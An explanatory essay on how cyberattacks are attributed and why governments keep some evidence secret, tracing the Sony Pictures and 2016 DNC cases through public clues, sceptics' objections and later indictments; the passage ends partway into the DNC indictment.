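# Contested attribution of cyberattacks and what it suggests about AI incidents claimed on secret evidence

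## How is a cyberattack attributed, and why is some of the evidence kept secret?

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for a cyberattack. It is public when a government or company openly names the culprit. Governments seldom did so until May 2014, when the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, but the practice has since become fairly routine. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, collected 164 statements in which one of four governments tied a cyber operation to another state: 109 from the United States, 32 from Germany, 17 from Australia and 6 from Japan. All of them gave details of the operation, but only some mentioned evidence, and only a few indicated how sure the government was.

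Much of the secret evidence comes from spying. Intelligence agencies withhold their "sources and methods", meaning the informants, intercepts and techniques behind a finding, because an adversary who learns of them can shut them off. Everyone outside the agency then has to decide how far to believe a claim they can only partly check. People faced that decision after the hack of Sony Pictures in 2014, the intrusion into the Democratic National Committee (DNC) in 2016, and the 2017 attack using NotPetya, a destructive program that hit Ukraine and then much of the world. They would face it again if a government announced that an AI system had caused or attempted serious harm, but classified the evidence.

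### Machines, people and states

Attributing a cyberattack can mean identifying the machines that carried it out, the person at the keyboard, or the party ultimately responsible, according to Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016). Lin illustrates the differences with a hypothetical intrusion into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which a man in Greece is controlling. He is a Chinese citizen and belongs to a Russian crime gang. The gang's boss recently had dinner with a friend in the FSB, Russia's security service, who complained about the San Francisco facility.

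Good forensic work might trace the attack from San Francisco to Arkansas to Greece, and other clues might identify the man. But people who knew every fact could still disagree about whether to blame Greece, China, the gang or Russia, because states have never agreed how close a state's tie to an attack must be for it to be held responsible. Lin borrows a scale from the cyber-policy scholar Jason Healey. At the bottom, a state forbids hacking but cannot stop it. Further up, it tolerates, encourages or directs the hacking, and at the top its own military or intelligence officers carry it out. So "Russia did it" can mean different accusations, and choosing between them is partly political.

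How far an investigator needs to trace an attack depends on the purpose. A system administrator who wants to stop the attack needs to identify only the machine. A prosecutor needs to identify a person, and a government that wants to deter the next attack needs to know who gave the order.

### What the evidence consists of

An investigation usually starts from an indicator of compromise, a technical trace that lets others recognise the same attacker. It may be a server address or a file's hash, a short string computed from the file that stays the same unless the file changes. It may also be a habit, such as sending junior staff a certain style of deceptive email and then moving through the network in a certain way. Anyone who has the indicators can search their own computers for them. A match suggests that two intrusions are related but does not identify who carried them out.

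Reused code can strengthen the link between two attacks. Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014), the usual starting point on how investigators work, takes as its main example Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and Duqu, which spied. The two programs shared modules that hardly anyone else could have had, and researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both. A tool that many criminals use is much weaker evidence. The security company FireEye also found suppliers who provide the same software to several hacking groups, and in those cases the code can identify the supplier but not the operator. Outsiders can repeat a code comparison if somebody publishes the samples.

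Researchers can only partly check evidence from shared servers. Attackers reuse servers to save money, and a researcher can often see that two operations contacted the same address. But identifying who rented the server requires the provider's records, which normally take a subpoena or a foreign police force to obtain. Even then, Lin notes, the provider may have kept its logs only briefly or put many customers behind one address.

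Investigators depend heavily on operators' mistakes to link machines to people. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike was following an intruder who used the name "cpyy". Registration data connected the name to a man called Chen Ping, and the researcher then found blogs and an online photo album. A folder labelled "office" contained pictures of military hats and a recognisable building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a unit of the Chinese army. Almost anyone could have retraced those steps while the pictures were online. Rid and Buchanan found the case convincing, though they report that staff at FireEye and Kaspersky, two other large security companies, put less trust in such research into online identities.

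Language and working hours are weaker clues. The servers of the Chinese officers charged in 2014 were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Outsiders can check such patterns when the data are public, but an attacker can fake them fairly easily.

None of this reliably shows who gave the order. To find that out, investigators want intercepted calls and messages, listening tools planted in a suspect's network before the attack, or an informant. The first known large state-on-state hacking campaign, which the Americans called Moonlight Maze, came to light in 1998. Military investigators began with the digital traces, then turned to intercepts, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for communications equipment that had recently appeared. Only this wider search let them attribute the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable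 certainty, and outsiders can check almost none of the evidence it produced.

Unlike the other evidence, motive can't be tested in a laboratory, though anyone can argue about it. Considering motive narrows the list of suspects, but it also lets prejudice influence the conclusion. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and then assume, without proof, that Iran sent them.

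The public can therefore usually verify less as an accusation moves from the machines used to the state responsible, though public evidence can sometimes implicate a state. In 2013 the security company Mandiant used open evidence to connect a long espionage campaign with Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The stolen material matched industries that China had declared strategic, the traffic came from the part of Shanghai where the unit is based, and Mandiant had found a memo about a special fibre-optic line that a state telecoms company had supplied for national defence. Mandiant claimed high confidence, but conceded that another secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers might have been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

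### From a seized server to a named ministry

An invented case shows how investigators combine evidence. Suppose an intruder wipes a port operator's files. The wiping program received commands from a rented server in a neighbouring country, and police there seize the server. On its disk they find a program whose hash matches that of the file from the port. The server's logs show forty logins through an anonymising service and one direct login from the capital of a state we can call Varnia. The email address used to pay for the server also appears on an old hobby forum, next to a photograph of a man outside an office block that houses a signals unit of Varnia's defence ministry.

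At this point the investigators have identified a machine and probably the person who used it, and his employer suggests that a state was involved. But the man could be moonlighting, or somebody could have stolen his accounts. Then an intelligence agency produces a recording, made the day before the attack, in which the man's superior asks whether the port job is ready, and the government publicly blames the ministry.

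Intelligence agencies use a confidence level to show how well the sources support a judgment. In the US definitions that Lin quotes, low confidence means that the information is questionable or too fragmentary to support solid inferences. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not good enough or corroborated enough for a higher level. High confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question allows a solid judgment, though the judgment can still be wrong. Security companies have borrowed the scale, and Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts it for the company's own reports. Confidence is separate from likelihood. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* explains that the US intelligence standard has a separate scale of terms for likelihood, including "roughly even chance", "likely"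 and "almost certainly", and that analysts should not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

In the port case, an analyst might have moderate confidence that the ministry was responsible before hearing the recording, and high confidence afterwards. If the government publishes the hash, the server address and the photograph but keeps the recording secret, a careful critic may well have only moderate confidence. Neither has reasoned badly, since the analyst has heard evidence that the critic has not.

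Rid and Buchanan argue on similar grounds that attribution is a matter of degree, whereas much earlier writing treated each case as either solved or unsolvable. Its quality depends on the investigators' skill and time and on how careful the attacker was. Uncertainty tends to grow as investigators move from asking how the intruder got in to asking who wanted it done and why. Rid and Buchanan also disputed the widespread belief that the internet makes attackers anonymous, and their position has held up well. Egloff and Smeets (2023) observe in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* that investigators have by now attributed a lot of the significant activity.

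Lin warns that officials may feel forced to sound more certain in public than the evidence warrants, because sceptics and the accused will seize on any uncertainty that officials admit.

### Why planted clues matter

A false flag is a set of traces that an attacker plants to make the attack look like someone else's work. False flags are especially damaging because attribution relies on combining weak clues. Lin compares the process to several radars that each make a faint sighting of the same target. One sighting means little, but all of them are unlikely to be wrong together, provided that the radars work independently. If each of three independent clues has a 30 percent chance of misleading, the chance that all three mislead is under 3 percent. But an attacker who sets the keyboard to Korean can also keep Korean office hours and borrow a known Korean tool. The three clues then mislead together,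 so the 3 percent figure no longer applies.

A source that the attacker does not know about, such as an intercept, restores some of the independence. That is one reason intelligence services may see through a deception that fools everyone else. The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet, suggests that attackers may be trying to weaken public confidence in attribution, and with it the political will to respond, rather than to fool the services. If so, a false flag can succeed even when the victim government knows who carried out the attack, as long as the government cannot show how it knows.

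### The choice to disclose

Attributing a cyberattack and defending that attribution in public are separate tasks. *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* (Egloff, 2020) divides the process at the public announcement. Before it, analysts and officials work out what happened and decide whether to say so publicly. After it, the accused state can deny everything and demand proof, domestic sceptics can offer other theories, and third parties can join the dispute for their own reasons.

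Publishing evidence has real drawbacks, partly because attackers read the reports too. When Kaspersky described a Spanish-language spying operation called Careto in February 2014, the operators dismantled it within an hour. After Mandiant's report on Unit 61398, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for nearly 160. Those reports exposed only technical traces, which attackers expect to happen now and then. If a government plays the recording from the port case, Varnia learns which telephone to stop using, and the government may be unable to listen in before the next attack. A public accusation also invites demands for retaliation that leaders may think unwise. And a state may prefer to stay vague, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the right balance* (2024), because an attacker that knows exactly what triggers a response can keep its next operation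 just below that threshold.

Staying silent also has drawbacks. If news of the intrusion leaks, the government loses control of the story. Other potential victims don't learn what to look for, and the attacker faces no consequences. Rid and Buchanan add that openness improves attribution, since outside experts can find what the first team missed. Companies and research institutes publicly analyzed different pieces of Stuxnet, and together they produced a much fuller account than any of them had alone.

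Rid and Buchanan also argue that detail makes the accuser more credible. Egloff disagrees, because he thinks governments have won acceptance for attributions without publishing specific data, and that the evidence the US government released in the Sony case weakened its claim when critics found other explanations for it. Neither side has strong evidence. Rid and Buchanan mainly compare two American announcements, without measuring what audiences believed, and Egloff's counterexample is a single case. Both could be right if credibility depends on how clearly the published evidence matches the conclusion. Egloff observes that doubt arises when the match is unclear. A government that releases the hash but withholds the recording leaves room for that doubt.

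Most governments choose something between full disclosure and silence. The least they can offer is a hint. In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described a destructive attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco and a few paragraphs later mentioned Iran's cyber ambitions. The press took this as an accusation, though Panetta never explicitly linked the two. A summary gives the judgment, perhaps with a confidence level, but leaves out the sources. In a partial release, the agency adds indicators of compromise or a few declassified facts.

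An indictment can look like proof while disclosing little of the forensic evidence. The 2014 charges against the Chinese officers listed six victim organisations, what the hackers took from them and when. But they contained few forensic details, fewer than Mandiant had published about the officers' unit 15 months earlier. Because the accused were in China, prosecutors were unlikely to have to produce the rest at a trial.

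Officials can also leave the attribution to a company or a newspaper. A company report keeps government sources hidden and lets ministers cite a conclusion without taking responsibility for it. According to Lin, the drawbacks are that such reports also serve as marketing and that officials may have privately told the company where to look. Companies keep secrets too. Google has told users that a state is attacking their accounts but declined to explain how it knows, saying the details would help the attackers. A leak to a newspaper makes more of the secret evidence public, but it comes from anonymous officials whom nobody can question.

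The last option is to show the evidence privately to people whose support matters. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy sent Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, to Paris to offer to show Charles de Gaulle the surveillance photographs. De Gaulle declined, saying the president's word was good enough. Lin doubts that many allies, or many Americans, would say the same today, after the claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction and Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance.

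## Why did experts doubt that North Korea hacked Sony Pictures, and what answered them?

In December 2014, the United States blamed North Korea for an attack on the Hollywood studio Sony Pictures, but many security experts would not take the president's word for it. The attack had become visible on 24 November, when employees who logged in saw a window headed "Hacked By #GOP", short for Guardians of Peace, and heard gunshots and a scream. Malware was wiping their computers, and Sony took between 7,500 and 8,000 workstations offline to stop it spreading. The fullest public account is FBI agent Nathan Shields's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (2018), which supported later charges against a North Korean programmer.

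Three days before the wiping began, the hackers emailed senior staff to demand money, without mentioning any film. After the wiping, they put unreleased films, financial records and employees' personal data online. At Christmas, Sony was due to release *The Interview*, a comedy in which the CIA recruits two television journalists to kill Kim Jong-un. North Korea had been protesting about it since the summer, and in October it wrote to the US National Security Council to threaten the film's makers with "due retaliation".

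On 8 December, the Guardians of Peace publicly demanded that Sony stop the film. On 16 December they warned people to keep away from cinemas showing it and to remember 11 September 2001. Large cinema chains dropped the film and Sony cancelled its Christmas release (Stumme, 2014, *US accuses North Korea of Sony hack*), though it later put the film online and in a few cinemas. On 19 December the FBI announced that the North Korean government was responsible. President Obama repeated the accusation that day and promised a proportionate response, while North Korea denied it.

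### The three published clues

In the Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, the FBI said it could not share everything because it had to protect sources and methods. It gave three reasons for blaming North Korea. The malware resembled other programs the FBI knew North Korean actors had developed, including in specific lines of code and encryption algorithms. Internet addresses associated with North Korea had communicated with addresses written into the Sony malware. And the attackers' tools resembled those used in a March 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters, which the FBI also attributed to North Korea.

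Two days later Marc Rogers went through the clues in *Why I still don't think it's likely that North Korea hacked Sony* (2014). He was the principal security researcher at the internet company CloudFlare and head of security for the hacker conference Def Con. He assumed that the "other programs" were Shamoon, which had wiped computers at the oil company Aramco in 2012, and DarkSeoul, the malware from the South Korean attacks. Researchers had listed similarities between these and the Sony malware, but some were weak. For example, Shamoon and the Sony malware both used a disk driver that anyone could buy. Criminals also sell, leak and rent out malicious code, so even a close match would not have identified the attacker. Robert Graham, another security researcher, made the same objection in Errata Security's *The FBI's North Korea evidence is nonsense* (2014). He wrote that hackers share tools,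 hijacked machines and even members.

Rogers found the addresses least convincing of all. A blogger called Krypt3ia had looked up seven of them, in Thailand, Poland, Italy, Bolivia, Singapore, Cyprus and the United States. All but the American one appeared to be public proxies, which anybody can use to hide where their traffic comes from, and spammers and criminals had used them too. Contact between North Korea and a proxy open to everyone proves little. The FBI didn't publish which North Korean machines had made contact, when or how often, which would have been more informative.

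The third clue depended on an earlier attribution that the FBI did not defend. Even if the tools matched, a reader who doubted that North Korea had attacked the South Korean banks had no new reason to blame it for the Sony hack. Rogers also accused the FBI of counting the malware evidence twice, since he thought the first clue already covered DarkSeoul.

Rogers's criticism was a fair reading of what the FBI had published, but part of it depended on a guess. The FBI never mentioned Shamoon or named the malware in its first clue, so he could not know whether the first and third clues overlapped. The FBI's published case was too vague for outsiders to confirm or refute, and Rogers accepted that the evidence did not rule North Korea out.

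### Other suspects

Some doubts predated the FBI statement. North Korea Tech's *Did North Korea hack Sony?* had answered "Probably Not" when the first press reports of a North Korean link appeared. On 18 December, in *Why the Sony hack is unlikely to be the work of North Korea*, Rogers (2014) guessed that the culprit was a disgruntled current or former employee. The malware contained file paths and passwords from inside Sony's network, and the attackers had passed up chances to make money, which made revenge look like the motive. They had also mentioned the film only after journalists speculated about it, so he suspected they had adopted the North Korean story as a joke and a diversion. The computer used to build the malware was set to Korean, but anyone could have changed that setting, and he thought a North Korean would have been unlikely to use standard Korean anyway.

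The security writer Bruce Schneier (2014), in *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, set out several possibilities without settling on one. The attack might have been a North Korean military operation, or the work of North Koreans acting independently, or of hackers who knew nothing of the film until they read about it. One group might have stolen the data and another made the threats, or the North Korean government might have taken over somebody else's attack. Schneier worried that analysts were choosing evidence to suit a story they already believed. He also compared the FBI's appeal to undisclosed evidence with the US government's claims about Iraqi weapons.

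Sam Glines, the head of the security company Norse, went further, telling CNN on 27 December that North Korea was "unequivocally" not responsible. A colleague told the Daily Beast that disgruntled employees had attacked in stages from as early as July. The blog Rogers Park Bench (2014) collected both statements. Norse presented its theory to the FBI on 29 December but did not convince the investigators, according to Techdirt's *FBI Still Standing By Its 'North Korea Did It!' Claims* (2014). The FBI said it had no credible information pointing to anyone else.

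Meanwhile, an unnamed official told reporters that North Korea had probably hired outside hackers because it lacked some of the skills it needed. Schneier called this nonsense in *More Data on Attributing the Sony Attack*, given how long the country had been running such operations. Prosecutors later described the attackers as North Korea's own programmers, so the briefing had needlessly given the sceptics another inconsistency.

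Taia Global, a security company run by Jeffrey Carr, commissioned a study of the hackers' imperfect English. Its linguists examined 20 unusual phrases to see whether they could be literal translations from another language. Fifteen matched Russian and nine matched Korean, so at least four matched both. The result favoured a Russian speaker, but the sample was tiny and did not rule out a Korean one. The study also covered only the person who wrote the messages. Shields later argued that an attack on this scale probably needed a team, with separate people for translation and malware. Prosecutors have since charged North Koreans, and no Russians, with the attack.

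### Unmasked addresses and the NSA

The FBI's director, James Comey, answered the critics in a speech on 7 January 2015. "They don't have the facts that I have," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI head details evidence that North Korea was behind Sony hack* (2015). Fortune (2015) reported that he had "very high confidence" in the attribution, a level that is not on the official scale.

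Comey also disclosed that the Guardians of Peace, who usually sent their emails through proxies, had sometimes "got sloppy" and connected directly from addresses that only North Koreans used. IBTimes UK's *Sony hackers 'got sloppy' and posted from North Korea servers* reported that he had urged the intelligence agencies to declassify this. It was better evidence than the public proxies, which anybody on the internet could use, because it narrowed the possible senders to people with access to a small North Korean network. But Comey did not publish the addresses, the messages or the connection times.

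Rogers and Graham were still unconvinced, according to We Need More Science's *Critics Say New Evidence Linking North Korea to the Sony Hack* (2015). They questioned whether anyone could be sure that only North Koreans used the addresses, and Rogers found it strange that people who had destroyed a company's computers to cover their tracks would forget to use a proxy. Carr (2015), in *FBI Director Comey's Single Point Of Failure on Sony*, objected that the whole case rested on one assumption, that an attack from a North Korean address must be a North Korean attack. But he quoted a report that a hacker had exposed a North Korean address for several minutes during the March 2013 attacks on South Korea. If that report was right, the same mistake in 2014 was less surprising than Rogers thought.

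Later that month the New York Times reported, citing officials, that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, had been inside North Korean networks since well before the attack. This explained why the government had sounded so sure despite the weak evidence it published. An agency that can watch an attacker's own machines does not depend on proxies or on similarities between programs, but outsiders could not examine what the NSA had collected. The report also raised the question of why nobody had warned Sony, and officials told the newspaper that the phishing emails of early September had not looked unusual at the time.

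### From a fake Facebook profile to Park Jin Hyok

Much more evidence appeared in September 2018, when a court unsealed the complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. Investigators had obtained about 100 search warrants for roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and had made about 85 formal requests to foreign countries. Shields used the results to connect the Sony attack to Park:

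1. In September 2014 a Facebook user called "Andoson David" posted links on the pages of two actors in *The Interview*, promising nude photographs of celebrities. The links led to malware on a hacked American web server. On 5 December somebody used the same server to send an executive at another entertainment company a link to stolen Sony data.
2. "Andoson David" had registered with a Gmail account named tty198410, one of several that the hackers ran under the alias "Kim Hyon Woo".
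3. The online storage for tty198410 held a password-protected file. Only one other account, ttykim1018, had access to it. Each account had the other among its saved contacts, and both had supplied the same distinctive piece of biographical information to a video service.
4. In May 2011 a user of ttykim1018 had introduced himself as "Jin Hyok". He was living in Dalian, a city in northeastern China, and planned to return home to get married.
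5. That January, a client in Dalian had received the résumé and photograph of a new developer, "Pak Jin Hek", another spelling of Park's name. He had worked since 2002 for Chosun Expo, which Shields calls a front company for the North Korean government. A foreign investigative agency told the FBI that the company earned money for a state hacking unit known as Lab 110.

No one at Sony seems to have clicked the "Andoson David" links. The hackers probably got in through an email sent on 25 September, which offered an employee an advertising video that was really malware. The malware was programmed to contact an address in China, and Sony's systems contacted that address seven times between 26 September and 6 October, six of them through that employee's account. The sender had opened the email account with a false postal address that also appeared on other accounts. The owner of one of those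 accounts had set up a Facebook profile, logged in to it from North Korea and looked up employees of AMC Theatres, a chain due to show the film.

This account weakens the insider theory. The malware contained the names of about 10,000 Sony workstations. Intruders who had been in the network for two months could have collected these themselves, so the list is weaker evidence of inside help than it first appears. Shields does not rule out an accomplice, and he says only that the employee "likely" clicked the link, but an accomplice is no longer needed to explain what the attackers knew.

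The hackers were also interested in the film much earlier than the public threats suggested. "Andoson David" was researching Sony, the film and its actors from 2 September. The hackers leaked other unreleased films but never *The Interview*, although it was on one of the servers they had broken into. Rogers was right that they demanded its withdrawal late, but wrong to infer that they had only just become interested in it. The hacked web server was used both to send malware to the actors and to distribute the stolen data, which counts against Schneier's idea that the group that stole the data was unrelated to the one that took up the film.

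Shields also had better evidence about addresses. Sony's own logs recorded a scan of one of its web servers on 22 September from an address in a block of 1,024 assigned to North Korea, with no public proxy in between. There was also evidence against an outsider having hijacked the North Korean machine. People using the same small group of addresses logged in to Chosun Expo accounts under their own names, and some of the hackers looked up North Korean television and food supplies. The name "Kim Hyon Woo" appears on accounts opened from a North Korean address in 2009. An impostor would have had to begin the deception five years before the film was due out and keep it up even in private, where no one was expected to see it.

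Rogers had objected that the malware evidence lacked proof that North Korea was behind DarkSeoul, and the complaint partly filled that gap. In March 2011 one of the "Kim Hyon Woo" accounts received a database listing 679 addresses of what appeared to be hacked computers. An antivirus company recognised 46 of the addresses from malware it had collected, and three of those malware samples matched ones that the security company McAfee had published in its study of the DarkSeoul hackers. On Rogers's point about dialect, an FBI analyst found that messages in ttykim1018 often used words common in North Korea and rare in the South.

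### What the charges left unproved

The evidence against Park himself is weaker than the evidence that North Koreans carried out the attack. Several people shared the accounts, and Shields does not say Park wrote or launched the wiping program. He argues that hackers keep strangers away from their working accounts, so Park's many connections to those accounts make him a member of the conspiracy. That is a reasonable inference, but a judge needed only probable cause to issue a warrant, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. The Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* notes that the charges are only accusations.

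Prosecutors also did not publish an order from Pyongyang. They inferred the government's responsibility from Park's employer, the targets and North Korea's tight control of internet access, since few people there can go online and officials watch those who do. The inference is strong, though some of the evidence about the employer comes from an unnamed witness and an unnamed foreign agency. Outsiders can look for the malware that Shields identifies, but they cannot inspect the login records that link the accounts.

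Comey's claim that the hackers sent emails directly from North Korea also remains impossible to check. In the complaint's account of the Sony attack, Shields traces the hackers' first email to a proxy service. He cites many direct connections from North Korea, but gives no example of a Guardians of Peace message sent over one. The complaint therefore supports Comey's conclusion with different evidence, and the emails Comey described in his speech are still secret.

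In February 2021 a court unsealed the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), which charged two more men, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il, alongside Park. Prosecutors now described all three as members of North Korean military intelligence. This accused the state more directly than saying that Park worked for a front company, but the claim has not been tested at trial.

### Did publishing the clues backfire?

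The critics' articles give some support to Egloff's view in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* that the released clues weakened the government's case. Rogers built his second article around the FBI's three clues. The addresses led Krypt3ia to an innocent explanation that an accusation alone would not have suggested. Comey's speech then prompted another round of specific objections.

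But Rogers had published ten reasons for doubt before the FBI released any clues, and the clues did not make him more certain that North Korea was innocent. Schneier's comparison with Iraq suggests that even without clues, people would have distrusted the accusation. Reactions also varied. Krebs (2014), a security journalist, wrote on 23 December that many experts agreed with the government, although a sizable number of his readers did not. After Comey's speech, Schneier (2015) used the headline *Further Evidence Pointing to North Korea as Sony Hacker*, which treated the new disclosure as evidence for the government's side.

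The case supports a narrower claim than Egloff's. Clues that are too vague to check, or that have an obvious innocent explanation, give critics something to dispute but not much reason to change their minds. The case does not show that silence would have worked better, because the sources are mostly articles by a few outspoken specialists, which don't show how the wider public would have reacted to an accusation presented without evidence.

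More evidence later persuaded at least one sceptic. Brian Martin of Risk Based Security had said in Vice's *The FBI Has Been Wrong About Hacks Against the US Before* that the FBI's technical reasoning was unsound. By December 2018, he accepted in The CyberWire's *Research Saturday* that "one way or another, North Korea was involved". He described how links had gradually accumulated between the Sony hack and later attacks, including the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Graham conceded less. In a later post on Errata Security, he took the official attribution to mean that North Korea was involved enough to justify sanctions, which left open who had done the hacking.

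A fuller release in early 2015 might have persuaded people sooner. Robert M. Lee, a former cyber officer in the US Air Force, wanted the public to see the unclassified analysis by Mandiant, the security company Sony had hired to investigate. Some of the evidence later used to answer the doubters was in Sony's own systems, and publishing it would not have exposed a spy or an intercept. Investigators found the email of 25 September on an employee's hard drive in December 2014. Sony's server logs recorded the scan from North Korea, although Shields does not say when anyone noticed it. Publishing the email, the malware and the logs would have offered a serious alternative to the insider theory and revealed a North Korean IP address that was not a public proxy.

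Such a report would have had limits. The attackers had destroyed so much data that no one could fully reconstruct what they did inside the network. Critics could also have discounted Mandiant's findings, since Rogers had already pointed out that blaming a state suited both Sony's managers and the security industry. And the evidence leading to Park came from years of warrants and requests to other countries, not from Sony's computers.

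Publishing everything the FBI knew could also have damaged the investigation. The hackers kept using several of the accounts after the Sony attack, including some in the attack on Bangladesh's central bank. If the FBI had named those accounts in January 2015, the hackers would probably have abandoned them, and investigators might never have connected the two crimes.

Comey's limited disclosure seems to have done less harm than such fears would suggest. He said publicly in January 2015 that the hackers had exposed North Korean addresses. Yet Shields reports that they kept working from the same four addresses, including the one in Sony's logs, until the end of that year. The NSA may have lost access without anyone disclosing the loss. Judging by the public record, though, the government could probably have released the evidence from Sony's network and kept the account names and intercepts secret.

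## What evidence tied Russia to the 2016 DNC intrusion, and what was withheld?

Technical evidence about the intrusion at the DNC, the committee that runs the Democratic Party, came out months before the US government accused anyone. On 14 June 2016, the DNC's security company announced that two groups of Russian spies had been inside the committee's network. On 22 July, three days before the party's convention, WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, released more than 20,000 DNC emails and other files. In October and November it published over 50,000 documents stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

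The US government eventually made three claims about these events: that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, broke in and took the files, that it passed them on for publication, and that President Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win the election. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the next. Someone could accept that the GRU was in the network but doubt that it supplied WikiLeaks, or accept both and doubt that Putin was trying to get Trump elected.

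### Two groups in one network

The FBI warned the DNC's computer contractor about suspicious activity in September 2015 and called again in each of the next three months, according to a timeline from CrowdStrike (2020), the DNC's security company. The contractor did not find signs of an intruder until 28 April 2016, when somebody was opening several users' password vaults. The DNC's lawyers contacted CrowdStrike two days later.

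CrowdStrike found two groups in the DNC's network, which it calls Cozy Bear and Fancy Bear. Cozy Bear had been there since the summer of 2015 and Fancy Bear since April 2016. They did not seem to be working together and had separately stolen the same login details. CrowdStrike thought this fitted the way Russia's intelligence services operate, since they compete with each other and rarely share information.

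The company said it knew both groups well from earlier intrusions. Fancy Bear had used X-Agent, a program that records keystrokes and transfers files, and X-Tunnel, which opens a connection out of the victim's network. To link Fancy Bear to a government, CrowdStrike looked at its past targets, which included defence ministries and other military victims. This pattern matched Russia's strategic interests and, the company wrote, "may indicate affiliation" with the GRU. CrowdStrike was more cautious about linking the group to the GRU than about identifying the group as Fancy Bear.

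CrowdStrike also published five file hashes and seven server addresses as indicators of compromise. It says two other security companies, Fidelis and FireEye, supported its analysis. Lee, who had wanted a similar release in the Sony case, wrote that private companies had been publishing solid evidence about these groups for years.

The day after CrowdStrike's announcement, someone using the name Guccifer 2.0 started a blog, claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker and posted what appeared to be DNC documents. CrowdStrike stood by its findings and said the blog might be Russian disinformation.

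*CrowdStrikeOut*, by the journalist Aaron Maté (2019), notes that the first documents were produced on a computer with Russian language settings and the username "Felix Dzerzhinsky", the name of the founder of the first Soviet secret police. It also argues that spies don't normally seek publicity in this way, and that some files Guccifer 2.0 advertised as coming from the DNC almost certainly came from somewhere else. The language settings could have been a Russian's mistake or a false flag, and anyone can type in a username. In June 2016, outsiders had little reason to believe Guccifer 2.0's claim to be Romanian, but they had no good evidence of who was behind the name.

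### The first official accusations

The US government made its first formal accusation on 7 October, in a joint statement from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. DHS and ODNI (2016) wrote that the intelligence agencies were "confident" that the Russian government had directed the theft of the emails. They were more cautious about the publication of the emails, writing only that the disclosures by WikiLeaks, Guccifer 2.0 and DCLeaks, a website that had been posting stolen emails since June, were "consistent with the methods and motivations" of Russian operations. They also wrote that Russia intended to interfere with the election, but did not mention either candidate.

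The statement contained no technical evidence and did not name the GRU. DHS and ODNI inferred from the operation's scope and sensitivity that only Russia's most senior officials could have authorised it. But they declined to blame the Russian government for scans of state election systems, even though most of the scans came from servers that a Russian company operated.

On 29 December, President Obama announced sanctions against Russia, and DHS and the FBI released a technical report called GRIZZLY STEPPE. The White House had said the report would help organisations defend their networks. But the *Joint DHS, ODNI, FBI Statement on Russian Malicious Cyber Activity* (2016) introduced it as an expansion of the October accusation, and many readers were looking for proof.

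Lee thought the report failed as a guide for defenders and confused readers who wanted evidence of attribution. He had several complaints:

- Its list of Russian hacking groups also included the names of malicious programs, and even "Powershell Backdoor", which describes a type of program that many attackers use.
- More than 30 percent of the internet addresses belonged to proxies, rented servers and similar services that all sorts of people use. The report did not give the dates when the Russians had supposedly used them.
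- It listed about 30 malicious files but linked only two of them to a named family of malware. Some of the supposedly newly declassified samples had been known since April.
- It did not separate the government's own data from material that private companies had supplied.

A defender who found one of these addresses in a network's records therefore couldn't tell whether the traffic was ordinary or came from Russian spies. One such match soon led to a false alarm at a Vermont electricity company. Eight of the 13 pages contained general security advice.

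Lee considered the attribution to Russia sound and suspected that officials had removed the most useful material while clearing the report for release. His criticism is therefore evidence of poor disclosure, but little evidence about the strength of the secret evidence. On 10 February 2017, DHS's computer emergency team, US-CERT (2017), announced a more thorough analysis of the intruders' methods. Lee thought it was much better than the first report.

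### High confidence with the sources removed

On 9 December 2016, Obama ordered a full review of Russian activity, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases declassified IC assessment of Russian activities and intentions*. The CIA, FBI and NSA carried it out, and a public version appeared on 6 January 2017. In ODNI's *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017), the agencies said the public version reached the same conclusions as the classified one but left out much of the supporting intelligence to protect sources and methods.

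The agencies now named the GRU and wrote that it had removed large volumes of data from the DNC by May 2016, but they attached no confidence level to that claim. They had high confidence that the GRU had used Guccifer 2.0 and DCLeaks to release stolen material and had passed DNC files to WikiLeaks. Three months earlier, they had described the disclosures only as "consistent with" a Russian operation. A note later added to Maté's article cites documents, declassified in 2025, in which the FBI and NSA expressed low confidence before the election that Russia was behind the leaks.

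Readers of the public version could not see what had changed. The agencies referred to "multiple corroborating sources" without identifying any. The one concrete reason they gave for connecting the GRU with DCLeaks was that the site had posted material from email accounts the GRU had targeted in March. But they did not list the accounts or explain how they knew who had targeted them.

### What prosecutors knew about the GRU

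*United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (Grand Jury for the District of Columbia, 2018) provided much more detail that July. In this indictment, Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference, charged 12 GRU officers. Prosecutors gave the officers' names, ranks and duties, and the street addresses of the two units where they worked. They alleged that Unit 26165 had done most of the hacking and that Unit 74455 had helped release the stolen material.

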